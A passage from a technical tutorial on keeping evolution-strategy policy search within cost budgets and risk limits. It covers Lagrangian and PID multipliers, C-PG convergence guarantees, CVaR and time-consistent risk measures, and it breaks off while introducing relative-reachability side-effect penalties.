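- its measured return rises by at least κs²/2, where κ is another constant.

The step size grows after a success. After a failure, it shrinks and the centre does not move. If e·s is 1, a centre with D's cost of 6 passes the first test. When s halves, the limit falls to 5.5 and the same centre fails.

Diouane and colleagues proved that some sequence of accepted centres converges to a feasible point where the gradient meets a standard condition for a constrained optimum. The proof requires a smooth objective and return estimates whose error shrinks with the square of the step size s, with at least a stated probability above one half. The number of episodes that must be averaged to reach this accuracy is proportional to 1/s⁴. In their experiments, the step size could fall from 0.1 to 0.001, which would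 multiply the number of episodes needed by 100 million.

The condition on cost is even stricter because the error must stay below e·s with probability 1. Averaging over random episodes generally cannot guarantee this, since the robot that jams in one episode out of ten can complete any finite number of trials without jamming.

The experiments covered five simulated control tasks with cost limits between 10 and 30. The method slightly exceeded the limits early in training, but its final policies met them on all five tasks. CPO did not keep its cost below the limit, and two Lagrangian methods kept costs low but got lower rewards on some tasks. The tested version chose its search directions partly from policy gradients computed with a critic, so the results do not show how well a purely black-box search would do. It also applied the barrier only to the proposed centre, while sampled candidates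 could exceed the budget and still influence the search direction. The "unrelaxable" constraint therefore restricts where the search settles but does not stop a robot from exceeding the budget during training.

### When no candidate is feasible

D, A and F are all infeasible, so if they were the only candidates, discarding infeasible ones would leave nothing to select. Runarsson and Yao write that evolution strategies traditionally handle this by first minimising the violation, then starting the main search from a feasible population. Deb's rules do this automatically by ranking the three candidates in the order D, A, F.

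This works only if candidates exceed the budget by different amounts, so the cost should count contact steps rather than flag whether a collision occurred. If no policy can meet the budget, the rules rank candidates only by cost, and return never affects selection.

When there are several constraints, *Cross-Entropy Optimization with Prioritized Constraints* (Roldan Sanchez, de las Heras Molins and colleagues, 2026) lets the designer rank them by priority. Its method, TierCEM, filters the candidates by the most important constraint, then by the next, and so on. If a filter would remove every remaining candidate, TierCEM instead selects the ones left before that filter that violate its constraint least. Progress on the task can be one of the constraints. The published algorithm sets no minimum number of survivors, so a single lucky candidate could become the whole elite, whereas Wen and Topcu's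 method always keeps k candidates.

Roldan Sanchez and colleagues tested TierCEM on planned action sequences rather than network weights. In one task, a lane to the goal ran through a forbidden disk, so the agent had to leave the lane or cross the disk. With progress ranked first, TierCEM reached the goal in all 20 runs under either order of the other two constraints, staying in the lane and avoiding the disk, and it violated only the lower-ranked one. Constrained cross-entropy never reached the goal and violated neither constraint, because standing still satisfied both. A weighted sum matched TierCEM when one constraint had 25 times the weight of the other, but the weights had to be swapped whenever the priorities changed.

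In a second task, pushing a block, both constraints could be met, and constrained cross-entropy met them while performing about as well as TierCEM. When the goal was moved farther away, constrained cross-entropy's final error rose from 21 to 88 pixels. TierCEM's error was 31 pixels, but it spent 57% of its steps outside the lane. If both limits are real safety requirements, stopping short of the goal is the better result, so TierCEM is useful only where someone has decided in advance which limit may be broken.

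## Enforcing a cost budget with Lagrange multipliers

A fixed penalty on contact works only if the designer guesses the right weight in advance. A Lagrange multiplier λ is a penalty weight that the search adjusts as it runs, raising it while the average cost is over the budget and lowering it while the cost is under. The update uses only the mean cost of each generation, so it needs no critic.

### The primal-dual update

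Let J_R and J_C be the average return and average cost over the search distribution. The Lagrangian is

J_R − λ(J_C − d), with λ ≥ 0.

The search changes the weights to raise this quantity and changes λ to lower it. Optimisation theory calls the weights the primal variable and λ the dual variable, hence the name "primal-dual". With an evolution strategy, each generation has four steps:

1. Run one episode with each perturbed policy and record its return Rᵢ and cost Cᵢ.
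2. Give each candidate the score Rᵢ − λCᵢ. The term λd is the same for all candidates, so the score can omit it.
3. Update the weights with the usual ES formula.
4. Set λ ← max(0, λ + η(C̄ − d)), where C̄ is the mean cost and η is a step size.

With d = 5 and η = 0.1, three generations with mean costs of 15, 11 and 7 give:

| Generation | Mean cost | Excess | λ before | λ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
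| 1 | 15 | 10 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 11 | 6 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 7 | 2 | 1.6 | 1.8 |

The search ignores cost in the first generation. In the third, the multiplier λ still rises because the robot is still over budget, and it stops changing only when the mean cost equals the budget of 5. If the robot can stay under budget without a penalty, λ falls to 0 and the search maximises return alone.

The multiplier λ penalizes every unit of cost, whereas the earlier fixed penalty applied only to the excess over the budget. Candidate B (return 70, cost 4) therefore overtakes candidate D (return 85, cost 6) at λ = 7.5, instead of at a fixed penalty coefficient of 15. Because the penalty is linear in cost, scores from single noisy episodes still average to J_R − λJ_C, so one episode per candidate is enough.

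### Average guarantees and last-iterate guarantees

Suppose the search could choose only among the six candidates from the ranking example. D has the best score when the multiplier is just below 5. C, with a return of 60 and a cost of 1, has the best score when the multiplier is above 5. B is the best single policy within the budget, but it does not rank first at any value of the multiplier.

With η = 0.1, each generation with D raises λ by 0.1 and each generation with C lowers it by 0.4. The search settles into a cycle of four generations with D and one with C. Over the cycle, the mean cost is exactly 5 and the mean return is 80. But if training stops at a random moment, there is an 80% chance that the final policy is D, which exceeds the budget.

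In *Last-Iterate Convergence of General Parameterized Policies in Constrained MDPs*, Mondal and Aggarwal (2024) criticise most convergence results for constrained learning for bounding the constraint violation of a policy picked at random from the whole training run. Under such a bound, a large violation in one iteration can be offset by a smaller one later. A last-iterate guarantee covers the final policy.

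In this example, no multiplier makes B, the best feasible policy, rank first. Such a multiplier exists if some policy is strictly within the budget and the search can use every Markov policy, including stochastic ones. A network of fixed size can represent only some of these policies, so the existence of a suitable multiplier has to be an assumption of the theory.

### The C-PG algorithm and its guarantee

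C-PG, which Montenegro and colleagues introduced in their 2024 paper on last-iterate convergence, is a primal-dual algorithm that works with noise in either the weights or the actions. It adds a regularisation term to the Lagrangian:

J_R − λ(J_C − d) + (ω/2)λ², with ω > 0.

The update for λ becomes λ + η(C̄ − d − ωλ), where the ωλ term shrinks λ slightly at every step. With ω = 0.1, the three generations above would end at λ = 1.77 instead of 1.8. For any fixed policy, λ now has a single best value, equal to the excess divided by ω, or 0 if the policy is within budget. The proof relies on this property. However, λ can now stay positive only if the cost exceeds the budget, so the search settles slightly over the budget, by ωλ.

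The convergence proof makes four assumptions:

- **Saddle point:** some pair of policy and price exists from which neither can improve alone.
- **Weak gradient domination:** at any fixed price, a policy's distance from the best achievable value is at most (‖gradient‖^ψ + β)/α, for constants α > 0, β ≥ 0 and ψ between 1 and 2. A policy far from the best must therefore have a large gradient, apart from the slack β.
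- **Smoothness:** the average return and cost change smoothly with the parameters.
- **Sound estimates:** the gradient estimates are unbiased and have bounded variance.

Let λ* be the multiplier at the saddle point of the original problem, and ε the remaining optimisation error. For a single constraint, the guarantee bounds the final search distribution's expected shortfall in return by ε + ωλ*²/2 and its expected violation by 4ε + ωλ*. Only amounts over the budget count towards the violation, so a training run that stays under budget cannot offset one that exceeds it. With λ* = 2 and ω = ε = 0.05, the expected violation is at most 0.3 steps of contact per episode. If λ* were known, setting the budget to 4.7 instead of 5 would compensate for this violation.

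To make both errors shrink together, ω has to shrink in proportion to ε. The number of updates then grows as follows:

| Gradient domination | Exact gradients | Gradients estimated from episodes |
|---|---|---|
| ψ = 1 | ε⁻² | ε⁻⁶ log(1/ε) |
| ψ = 2 | ε⁻¹ log(1/ε) | ε⁻⁴ log(1/ε) |

With estimated gradients, the proof needs only one episode per update, so the right-hand column also gives the number of episodes. Ignoring the logarithm, halving the error takes 64 times as many episodes when ψ = 1 and 16 times as many when ψ = 2. The known lower bound for problems with finitely many states and actions grows as ε⁻², so it rises by a factor of 4 when the error is halved. None of these rates depends on the number of states or actions. But if β is above zero, an error of β/α remains no matter how long the search runs.

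Mondal and Aggarwal reach a sample complexity of order ε⁻⁴ for sufficiently expressive policy classes, but a black-box search can't use their method. The method estimates the advantage of every action in a sampled state by restarting episodes from that state, and it uses the gradients of the action probabilities to compute each update.

### Noise in the weights against noise in the actions

C-PGPE, the version of C-PG that adds noise to the weights, draws weight vectors from a normal distribution, runs one episode with each, and updates the centre using the raw scores Rᵢ − λCᵢ. With a fixed spread, this is the ES update from the start of this section. The main difference is that C-PGPE updates λ from a fresh batch of episodes drawn around the new centre, so half of its episodes are used only to measure cost. C-PGAE adds noise to the actions instead and uses the policy gradient. Both can also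 constrain risk measures such as CVaR, although the convergence proof covers only average costs.

The experiments compared these methods with primal-dual methods that estimate values. In a grid world with 49 cells, C-PGAE trained a policy with 196 weights using 10 episodes per update. The two value-estimating methods needed another 245 episodes per update to estimate the value of every state and state-action pair, and took more episodes overall to solve the problem.

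The second test was a linear control problem with two state variables, two action variables and 50 steps per episode. The cost measured control effort, and the budget was 0.9. C-PGPE and C-PGAE each ran 6,000 updates of 100 episodes. Two actor-critic methods each ran 1,000 updates of 600 episodes, 500 of which went to the critic, so all four methods had 600,000 episodes each. Both C-PG versions solved the problem with fewer episodes than the actor-critic methods, which were also very sensitive to the critic's settings. Dropping the critic therefore saved data on this small problem, where C-PGPE's controller had only four weights.

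Montenegro, Cesani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, added a robot control task with a cost budget of 1,000. Both C-PG versions kept to the budget more reliably than two other methods. The comparison is uneven because the C-PG versions used undiscounted episodes of 100 steps, while the other two used discounted episodes of 1,000 steps.

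The 2025 experiments on the simulated robots Swimmer and Hopper compared weight noise with action noise more directly. C-PGPE learned more steadily than C-PGAE because it draws its noise once per episode instead of at every step. But C-PGPE learned poorly when the noise was too large. A separate test on the linear control problem compared ω = 0, 0.0001 and 0.01. The largest value led to the largest violation, as the theorem predicts.

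### How far the guarantee reaches for deep networks

All the controllers in these experiments were linear or tabular. The C-PGPE controllers had 16 weights on Swimmer and 33 on Hopper, so the results are weak evidence of how the methods would work on networks with thousands or millions of weights.

Smoothness is the easiest assumption for an ES to meet. If returns and costs are bounded, averaging over Gaussian noise makes J_R and J_C smooth even when a single collision score jumps. Gradient domination is much harder to meet. Proofs exist for tabular policies and for policies in which every direction in weight space measurably affects the action probabilities, but deep networks usually have many directions that have no effect. The earlier robot with one weight also shows how the condition can fail. At θ = 0.5, nearly every candidate hits the table, so the gradient is almost zero although much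 better policies exist. The theorem can cover this case only if β is so large that the guarantee is weak.

The number of weights also enters through the constants. For C-PGPE, the 2025 paper bounds the variance of the gradient estimate by a quantity proportional to

m(1 + λ)²/(Nσ²)

for m weights, N episodes and one constraint. Raising λ from 0 to 1.8 multiplies this bound by almost 8, so an update may need 8 times as many episodes just because the price went up. The slack β also grows at least with σ√m. At σ = 0.01, this factor is 0.04 for 16 weights and 10 for a million.

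The budget in all these results again applies to the perturbed policies on average, not to the centre.

### The fitness-scaling trap

C-PGPE uses raw scores, but most ES implementations rescale them. The order of operations then matters. Suppose the returns in one generation have a standard deviation of 20 and the costs one of 4. If the code standardises each of them before combining them, a candidate's score is, up to a constant,

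R/20 − λC/4 = (R − 5λC)/20.

The search now penalizes each step of contact by 5λ, so the actual penalty at λ = 1.8 is 9. In the ranking example, raising the penalty from 1.8 to 9 moves candidate C from fourth to first and D from first to fourth.

A constant factor of 5 would do limited harm, because λ could settle at a fifth of its usual value. It would still make λ's effective step size 5 times larger, and any cap on λ would allow a penalty 5 times larger than intended. A factor that changes during training is worse. As the robot learns to avoid furniture, the spread of its costs might fall from 4 to 1. The factor would then rise from 5 to 20, quadrupling the penalty per unit of cost even though λ has not changed.

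The remedy is to compute R − λC first, in original units, and then standardise or rank the result. Dividing the combined score by any positive number doesn't change the weight of cost relative to reward, and ranking preserves the order. The update for λ must also use the raw mean cost. Standardised costs always average zero, so the measured excess over the budget would be −5 in every generation and λ would drop to 0.

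Ranking after combining can let λ rise without any further effect on the update. For the robot that jams against a table in one episode out of ten, the mean cost of 10 keeps λ rising, but once the jammed episodes rank last, a higher λ cannot push them any lower. Standardised scores preserve the size of the accident but are more sensitive to a single outlier. Ranking also biases the gradient estimate, so C-PG's guarantee no longer applies.

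### What carries over from RCPO and CPO

Reward constrained policy optimisation (RCPO), which Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor published in 2019, subtracts λc from the reward at every step and trains a critic on the result. It updates λ slowly so that the policy has time to adapt to each value. Over an undiscounted episode, the penalised rewards add up to R − λC, so an ES can use the same objective without the critic. The ES loses the critic's estimates for single actions, but it can rescore recorded episodes as soon as λ changes, whereas a critic trained with the old λ has to relearn its predictions.

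RCPO updates λ more slowly than the policy, but C-PG's theory requires the reverse. Its step size for the policy is smaller than its step size for λ by a factor of about ω². Updating λ slowly is therefore a design choice, and C-PG's guarantee does not cover it.

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which Achiam, Held and colleagues published in 2017, relies more on step-level information. Each update looks for the policy with the highest predicted return, while keeping the predicted cost within the budget and the new action probabilities close to the old ones. The limit on action probabilities is a trust region, which keeps the policy where the predictions are reliable. CPO predicts the change in cost from cost advantages, which come from a cost critic, and calculates its multiplier from scratch at each update.

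An ES can imitate this structure. The ES gradient formula, with cost in place of return, gives the slope of the average cost without a critic. If the mean cost is 4.5 and the slope is 50 steps of contact per unit of weight, the weight can rise by 0.01 before the predicted cost reaches 5. A limit on how far the centre moves can replace the trust region. For two normal distributions with the same σ, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual measure of difference, is the squared distance between their centres divided by 2σ². But a small change in weights can cause a large change in actions, so CPO's bound on the violation after each update does not apply to the ES.

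| Component | Method | With whole-episode scores |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplier | RCPO, CPO | Carries over |
| Penalty at each step | RCPO | Becomes R − λC |
| Critic for penalised reward | RCPO | Episode totals replace it, with no credit for single actions |
| Cost critic and cost advantage | CPO | An ES estimate of the cost slope can replace them |
| Trust region over actions | CPO | A limit on the search distribution is a weaker substitute |

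### Augmented Lagrangian CMA-ES

A price alone could not make B rank first among the six candidates. An augmented Lagrangian adds a quadratic term that can. With g = C − d for the excess and ρ > 0 for the weight of the new term, the score is

R − λg − (ρ/2)g² if λ + ρg ≥ 0, and R + λ²/(2ρ) otherwise.

The second case stops the quadratic term from penalising candidates that are far below the budget. With λ = 8 and ρ = 2, B scores 77, C and D score 76, and the others score less. As λ adjusts, the search alternates between B and D, whose costs are 4 and 6, instead of between C and D, whose costs are 1 and 6. It could settle on a good policy with a cost of 5 if it could reach one. Unlike C-PG's regularisation, the augmented score doesn't need a lasting violation to keep λ from falling.

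In 2016, Atamna, Auger and Hansen used this augmented score with CMA-ES. The method combines return and cost before ranking candidates, which avoids the scaling trap. After each generation, it updates λ using the constraint value at the new mean of the search distribution. It also adapts ρ, because a small ρ slows progress on the constraint and a large one distorts the search. They tested the method on simple mathematical functions with one linear constraint and exact values.

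Episode costs are noisy, so squaring the excess over budget creates a bias. If a candidate's cost has a standard deviation of 4 across episodes, estimating its squared excess from a single episode adds 16 on average. With ρ = 2, the candidate loses 16 points on average even if its true mean cost is exactly on budget. Averaging the cost over 16 episodes before squaring reduces this loss to 1 point.

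### Violations and oscillation while the price adapts

A multiplier that starts at 0 rises only when policies exceed the budget. In the first example, the excesses of 10, 6 and 2 add up to 18, which raises λ to 0.1 × 18 = 1.8. In general, reaching a value λ* takes a total excess of λ*/η. With 100 candidates per generation, the robot makes 1,800 steps of contact beyond its budget before λ reaches 1.8. This is acceptable in simulation but often not on a physical robot. Starting λ at a higher value reduces the excess, as does a log barrier, which penalises a policy before it reaches the budget.

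A larger η also reduces the total but makes the search oscillate. The multiplier reflects past excesses, so it is still high when the cost first falls to 5. The search then pushes the cost lower than the budget requires, the multiplier falls, and the cost rises above the budget again.

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel proposed a remedy from control engineering in 2020, the PID controller (proportional, integral, derivative). It sets the price to

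λ = max(0, K_P · excess + K_I · accumulated excess + K_D · latest rise in cost).

The ordinary multiplier uses only the middle term, the integral. With K_P = K_I = 0.1 and the same mean costs of 15, 11 and 7, adding the proportional term changes the multiplier from 1.0, 1.6 and 1.8 to 2.0, 2.2 and 2.0. The multiplier then acts sooner and starts to fall while the mean cost is still coming down to the budget. The derivative term reacts to rising costs, so if the mean cost goes from 4 to 5, the multiplier increases before the robot exceeds its limit. The 2025 C-PG paper notes that PID control smooths oscillations around the cost limit and works with any policy optimisation method. An ES can use PID control unchanged because the controller needs only the mean cost.

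PID control doesn't remove the initial violations by itself. When the cost settles at the budget, the proportional and derivative terms are zero, so the integral term must supply the whole multiplier. Reaching a multiplier of 1.8 with K_I = 0.1 therefore still takes a net accumulated excess of 18. However, the proportional and derivative terms damp the oscillation, which makes a larger K_I practical. With K_I = 0.3, the required excess falls to 6.

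The derivative term needs reasonably large populations. If episode costs have a standard deviation of 4, the difference between two generations' mean costs has a standard error of about 0.6 with 100 episodes per generation and 1.8 with 10. With only 10 episodes, a real rise of one step of contact would be hard to tell from noise, so either K_D should be small or the mean cost should be smoothed over several generations.

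## Choosing between average cost and tail risk

The multiplier λ responds only to the mean cost, and a mean can hide a rare bad episode. Suppose the robot in the furnished room runs ten episodes with these steps of contact:

0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 30

The mean is 5, exactly on budget, although one episode accounts for 60% of the contact. If contact only wears down the robot's bumper, limiting the mean is sensible because wear adds up across episodes. But if 30 steps of contact can push over a bookcase, the limit should apply to the worst episodes.

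### Conditional value at risk

CVaR, the mean cost of a chosen worst fraction of episodes, is (8 + 30)/2 = 19 for the worst 20% of the ten above. For a worst fraction q, the general formula, which Rockafellar and Uryasev published in 2000, is

CVaR_q(C) = min over v of { v + E[max(0, C − v)]/q }.

This minimum occurs at the value at risk (VaR), the lowest cost that at most a fraction q of episodes exceed. Here the VaR is 5, and two episodes exceed it, by 3 and 25. The mean excess over all ten episodes is 2.8. Dividing that by 0.2 gives 14, and adding the VaR gives a CVaR of 19. The formula also works when the fraction doesn't correspond to a whole number of episodes. At 25%, for example, the CVaR is 16.2. At 100%, it is the mean cost. Some papers write the worst 20% as level 0.2, and others as level 0.8.

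The VaR alone doesn't measure how bad the worst episodes are. If the last episode had 100 steps of contact instead of 30, the VaR would still be 5, but the CVaR would rise to 54. Variance counts unusually good results as risk, as well as bad ones. *Policy Gradient for Coherent Risk Measures* (Tamar, Chow and colleagues, 2015) trained agents to choose between three assets. The third had infinite variance because of its occasional huge gains, but was more likely than the first to exceed any given return. An agent trained with a penalty on standard deviation still chose the first asset, while one penalised only for results below the mean chose the third.

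CVaR is a coherent risk measure, which means that it meets four conditions:

- A cost that is at least as high in every outcome is at least as risky.
- Adding a fixed cost raises the risk by that amount.
- Doubling every cost doubles the risk.
- A blend of two costs is never riskier than the same blend of their separate risks.

VaR fails the last condition. CVaR is never below the mean, so a CVaR limit of 5 is stricter than a limit of 5 on average cost, and the tail limit usually has to be set separately.

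### Turning a risk measure into an episode score

The CVaR of episode totals is a static risk measure, meaning that it is applied once to the distribution of whole-episode totals. This suits an ES, which can estimate it from a sample of those totals alone. For a fixed v, an episode with total cost C gets the score max(0, C − v)/q, which the ES can use like any other episode score. After each generation, the ES resets v to the VaR of the latest costs.

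Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2015), in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, derived the gradient of CVaR for policies that choose actions at random. With noise in the weights instead, the same argument gives

∇CVaR_q = E[(C − v)ε | C ≥ v]/σ.

In an ordinary ES update, subtracting a constant from every score affects only the noise in the estimate. Here the formula must subtract v, because changing the weights also changes which episodes belong to the worst fraction. Suppose a policy has a single weight, with θ = 0 and σ = 0.1, and each episode costs 10 plus the perturbed weight. The true slope is 1. For the worst half of the episodes, v is 10 and the formula gives 1, but without v it gives about 81.

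Montenegro and colleagues cover several risk measures in C-PG with a single form, which Bisi and colleagues introduced in 2022:

risk = min over v of { E[f(C, v)] + g(v) }.

The functions f and g determine the measure, and v is one more number to optimise alongside the weights. The last column of the table shows whether a learner that adds noise to its actions can still credit each step's cost only to the actions up to that step.

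| Risk measure | f(C, v) | g(v) | Per-step estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | C | 0 | Yes |
| Mean plus κ × variance | (1 − 2κv)C + κC² | κv² | For the C term only |
| CVaR | max(0, C − v)/q | v | No |
| Probability that C ≥ n | 1 if C ≥ n, otherwise 0 | 0 | No |

The per-step estimator fails for CVaR because the excess depends on the episode's total. If v is 8 and an episode has 5 steps of contact early and 5 late, the excess is 2, although neither group exceeds 8 alone. For the last two measures, the step-based learner therefore credits every action with the whole episode's score and loses an advantage it normally has over ES. As with the worst cost in an episode, it can recover some of that advantage by keeping a running total and assigning each step the amount it adds to the excess. In this example, the early contact adds 0 and the late contact adds 2.

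### Risk across candidates and the risk of each candidate

An ES has two sources of randomness, the noise in the weights and the chance events within an episode, so it is easy to confuse two quantities. Suppose half the candidates always have a cost of 0 and the other half always have a cost of 10.

- Joint risk pools the episodes of all candidates. The worst half of the pool consists of episodes that cost 10, so the CVaR is 10.
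- Per-candidate risk computes a CVaR for each candidate and then averages. Half the candidates have a CVaR of 0 and half have a CVaR of 10, so the result is 5.

Joint risk is always at least as high as per-candidate risk, because it uses one threshold v for all candidates, while per-candidate risk uses the best v for each. C-PGPE limits joint risk. *Adaptive Risk Sensitive Model Predictive Control with Stochastic Search* (Wang, So and colleagues, 2020) describes both quantities and uses per-candidate risk. Its algorithm runs each candidate many times, computes its CVaR, and gives candidates with a lower CVaR exponentially more weight in the update.

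Per-candidate risk is the better guide for deployment, because differences between candidates no longer matter once the search ends. However, it is still an average over perturbed networks, so the unperturbed network at the centre of the search distribution needs its own test. Joint risk describes the episodes run during the search, so it is the measure to use for damage during training on a physical robot.

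One episode per candidate is enough to estimate joint risk, but estimating per-candidate risk takes many. With a single episode, a candidate's sample CVaR is just that episode's cost, so averaging over candidates gives the ordinary mean cost. The robot from the earlier example, which jams for 100 steps in one episode out of ten, has a true CVaR of 100 for the worst 10% of episodes. Its sample CVaR averages only 10 with one episode and 65 with ten.

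### How many episodes the tail needs

A CVaR estimate from N episodes depends mainly on the qN worst ones. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the error for a known threshold v. Let m be the mean excess over v among the tail episodes and S the mean squared excess. The squared relative error of the estimated excess is then

S/(m²qN) − 1/N.

If the excess follows an exponential distribution, S/m² is 2. For the worst 5%, the standard error is then 62% of the mean excess with 100 episodes and still 20% with 1,000.

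Importance sampling reduces this error by generating bad episodes more often and giving each one less weight. Tamar, Glassner and Mannor tested it on Tetris, where the tail was the worst 1% of the 200 games in each update, or only two games. Importance sampling made training converge more than twice as fast. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026) instead fits a distribution to the losses above a high threshold. Over four runs, this made early training steadier than averaging the few worst losses, but the final risk was about the same.

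CVaR policy gradients train only on the worst episodes, so they also discard most episodes, including the best ones, from which the policy could learn. *Return Capping* (2025) keeps every episode but lowers any return above a cap to the cap. With the right cap, this provably leaves the CVaR problem unchanged.

Ignoring good episodes can stop the search, a failure that *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls "blindness to success". Suppose 30 of 100 candidates spend all 100 steps jammed against a table and the other 70 touch nothing. For the worst 20%, v is 100 and no episode exceeds it, so the joint CVaR gradient is zero although 70 candidates have solved the problem. Per-candidate scores avoid this because the update moves toward the 70 good candidates. With joint risk, the search can instead start at q = 100% (the mean cost) and lower q gradually.

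### Experiments with sampled tail risk

Tamar, Glassner and Mannor also trained a Tetris policy on the worst 5% of games, with 1,000 games per update and no critic. Its average score was lower than that of a policy trained with an ordinary policy gradient, but it scored higher in its worst games. It avoided deep gaps between columns, which can earn a large score when filled but raise the stack.

Montenegro and colleagues compared risk measures on Swimmer, a simulated robot, with a limit of 50 on a cost for its actions. With noise in the weights, every risk measure led to lower costs than the average-cost limit, and CVaR led to the lowest, with similar task performance. With noise in the actions, CVaR and violation-probability limits made little difference. The CVaR result is partly expected, because a CVaR limit of 50 is stricter than a mean limit of 50.

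Wang and colleagues compared their stochastic search with SDPG, which optimises CVaR with a critic. The tasks were swinging up a pendulum and a pole on a cart, with noise in the controls. The table gives the CVaR of the cost for the worst 10% of episodes.

| Task | Noise level | Stochastic search | SDPG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.3 | 170.7 | 172.9 |
| Pendulum | 3.0 | 203.7 | 206.8 |
| Cartpole | 0.3 | 292.3 | 302.8 |
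| Cartpole | 2.0 | 326.9 | 659.6 |

The search did better throughout. Wang and colleagues attribute this to replanning during each episode, whereas SDPG's policy stayed fixed after training. The search also chose among sequences of controls, not network weights. The experiment therefore shows that random search can work with sampled CVaR, but not that an ES-trained network would beat one trained with a critic.

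### Dynamic risk measures and time consistency

A dynamic risk measure evaluates risk again at every step, given what has happened so far. *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation* (2026) defines such a measure as time-consistent if it meets the following condition. Suppose two plans cost the same now, and the first is no riskier than the second from the next step onward, whatever happens. Then the first must be no riskier now. Under standard conditions, a time-consistent measure has the nested form

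c₁ + ρ(c₂ + ρ(c₃ + …)),

where each ρ is a one-step risk measure, such as CVaR, applied to what may happen next. *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) notes that reinforcement learning papers often use "dynamic" and "nested" interchangeably, although a dynamic measure need not be time-consistent.

Static CVaR is not time-consistent. Suppose the robot learns halfway through an episode whether the rest of the room is clear or cluttered, which are equally likely. It can then take a careful or a quick route. Where the table gives two costs, each has probability one half. Both CVaR columns average the worst half of outcomes.

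| Plan | Cost if clear | Cost if cluttered | Mean | Static CVaR | Nested CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always careful | 0 | 10 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Always quick | 0 or 2 | 0 or 12 | 3.5 | 7 | 12 |
| Careful if clear, quick if cluttered | 0 | 0 or 12 | 3 | 6 | 12 |

At the start, static CVaR favours "always quick" over "always careful" (7 against 10). Halfway through, it favours the careful route in both rooms (0 against 2 in the clear room and 10 against 12 in the cluttered one). Nested CVaR computes the risk within each kind of room and then across the two, so it favours the careful route from the start. This makes it consistent, but the careful plan has both a higher mean and a higher whole-episode CVaR than the mixed plan in the last row.

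*Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures* (Iancu, Petrik and Subramanian, 2012) points out that nesting is not always more cautious. Suppose two rooms are equally likely. The cluttered room always costs 10, and the clear room costs 0 except for a 100-step jam in 4% of cases. Static CVaR for the worst half is 13.6. Nested CVaR is only 10, because the clear room's own CVaR is 8 and the worst half therefore contains only the cluttered room. The nested value does not reflect the rare jam in the clear room.

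An ES avoids the practical difficulty with static CVaR because it scores complete policies and never reconsiders them during an episode. Wang and colleagues make this argument for methods that optimise the policy directly. *Safety-Aware Optimal Control of Stochastic Systems Using Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2018) describes such precommitment and dynamic risk measures as the two ways to handle the inconsistency. The inconsistency matters again if an operator or planner recomputes the CVaR during an episode, as the replanning in Wang and colleagues' experiments does.

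### What nested evaluation needs

To compute nested CVaR for the two routes, the search needs a separate risk estimate for each kind of room, which it could get by sorting the recorded episodes into two groups. A real robot, however, rarely reaches exactly the same position twice, so each position usually has only one recorded continuation, which is not enough to estimate a tail. Tamar, Chow and colleagues address this by using a critic that estimates risk from each state and by sampling several possible next states for every state visited.

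A black-box search could replace the critic with branching simulation if the simulator can restart from a saved state. Branching two ways at each of 100 steps would require about 10³⁰ paths per candidate. Branching 20 ways at three checkpoints would require 8,000 paths per candidate, or 800,000 for a generation of 100 candidates, but the nested measure would then cover only three stages and ignore how risk changes between checkpoints.

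Adding the accumulated cost to the state solves a different problem: the best action under static CVaR may depend on the cost so far, as it may with a hard budget for every episode. Tamar, Glassner and Mannor cite a result by Bäuerle and Ott that, under certain conditions, a function of the accumulated reward is enough extra information. For costs, the useful input is the remaining threshold (v minus the accumulated cost), which a counter can again supply. *Beyond CVaR* (2025) uses the same idea with discounted rewards, subtracting each reward from the threshold and dividing the result by the discount factor.

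Keeping the original threshold also makes decisions consistent. In the example with two routes, the mixed plan has v = 0, so the robot should minimise its mean remaining cost. In the clear room, the careful route costs 0 on average and the quick one costs 1. In the cluttered room, the averages are 10 and 6, so the robot sticks to the mixed plan. The objective is still static CVaR, not nested CVaR, and the reversal returns if someone discards the threshold and computes a new CVaR halfway through.

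*A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (2015) notes that a constrained problem may also be time-inconsistent, even when its objective and constraint both use time-consistent measures. The paper addresses this by tracking the remaining risk allowance as part of the problem's state.

### The case for each kind of measure

The main argument for a static measure is that people can understand its limit. An operator can check a log to see whether "the worst 5% of episodes average at most 20 steps of contact." Iancu and colleagues add that a single measure is easier to calibrate from data. A nested measure needs a risk setting for every stage, and even if all the settings are equal, the final number has no simple relation to them. Managers also told Iancu and colleagues that they feared compounding risk over time would make the assessment too conservative.

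A nested risk measure is preferable when people or software will reconsider the plan during an episode, because its ranking of plans does not reverse partway through. It also splits the problem into stages, so a step-based learner can use dynamic programming. These advantages matter less for an evolved network that runs unchanged from start to finish.

Time consistency alone is weak evidence that a policy handles risk well. *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (2026) takes any policy that no other policy uniformly beats and constructs nested risk measures under which it is time-consistent. Even a policy trained on static CVaR can be time-consistent in this sense. *Insights on Time-consistent Deep Hedging under Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures* (2026) cites a result by Godin that, under technical conditions, static CVaR is consistent with a conditional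 CVaR whose level changes over time. Those levels are hard to derive, so an operator who wants a particular level of caution at every step has to specify it directly and needs conditional risk estimates to enforce it.

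## Penalising side effects without step-by-step learning

A cost budget limits only the kinds of damage the designer has listed. It penalises the robot in the furnished room for touching furniture, but not for breaking the vase in the corner if the designer left the vase off the list. An impact penalty instead applies to changes to the surroundings in general, so the designer does not need to list fragile objects.

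Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, built such a penalty from two parts. The baseline is the state to compare with, and the deviation measure d is the distance from it. The reward for a step becomes

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁),

where s′ is the baseline state and β is the penalty weight.

### Relative reachability

A simple deviation measure is how hard it is to get back to the baseline state. However, it takes its maximum value after any irreversible change, so breaking one vase costs as much as breaking a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues therefore looked at all the states that the agent could still reach. For states x and y, let

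R(x; y) = max over policies of E[γᵣᴺ],

where N is the number of steps from x to y and γᵣ is a discount of at most 1. With γᵣ = 1, R is the best achievable chance of ever getting from x to y. Relative reachability is the average loss over all states:

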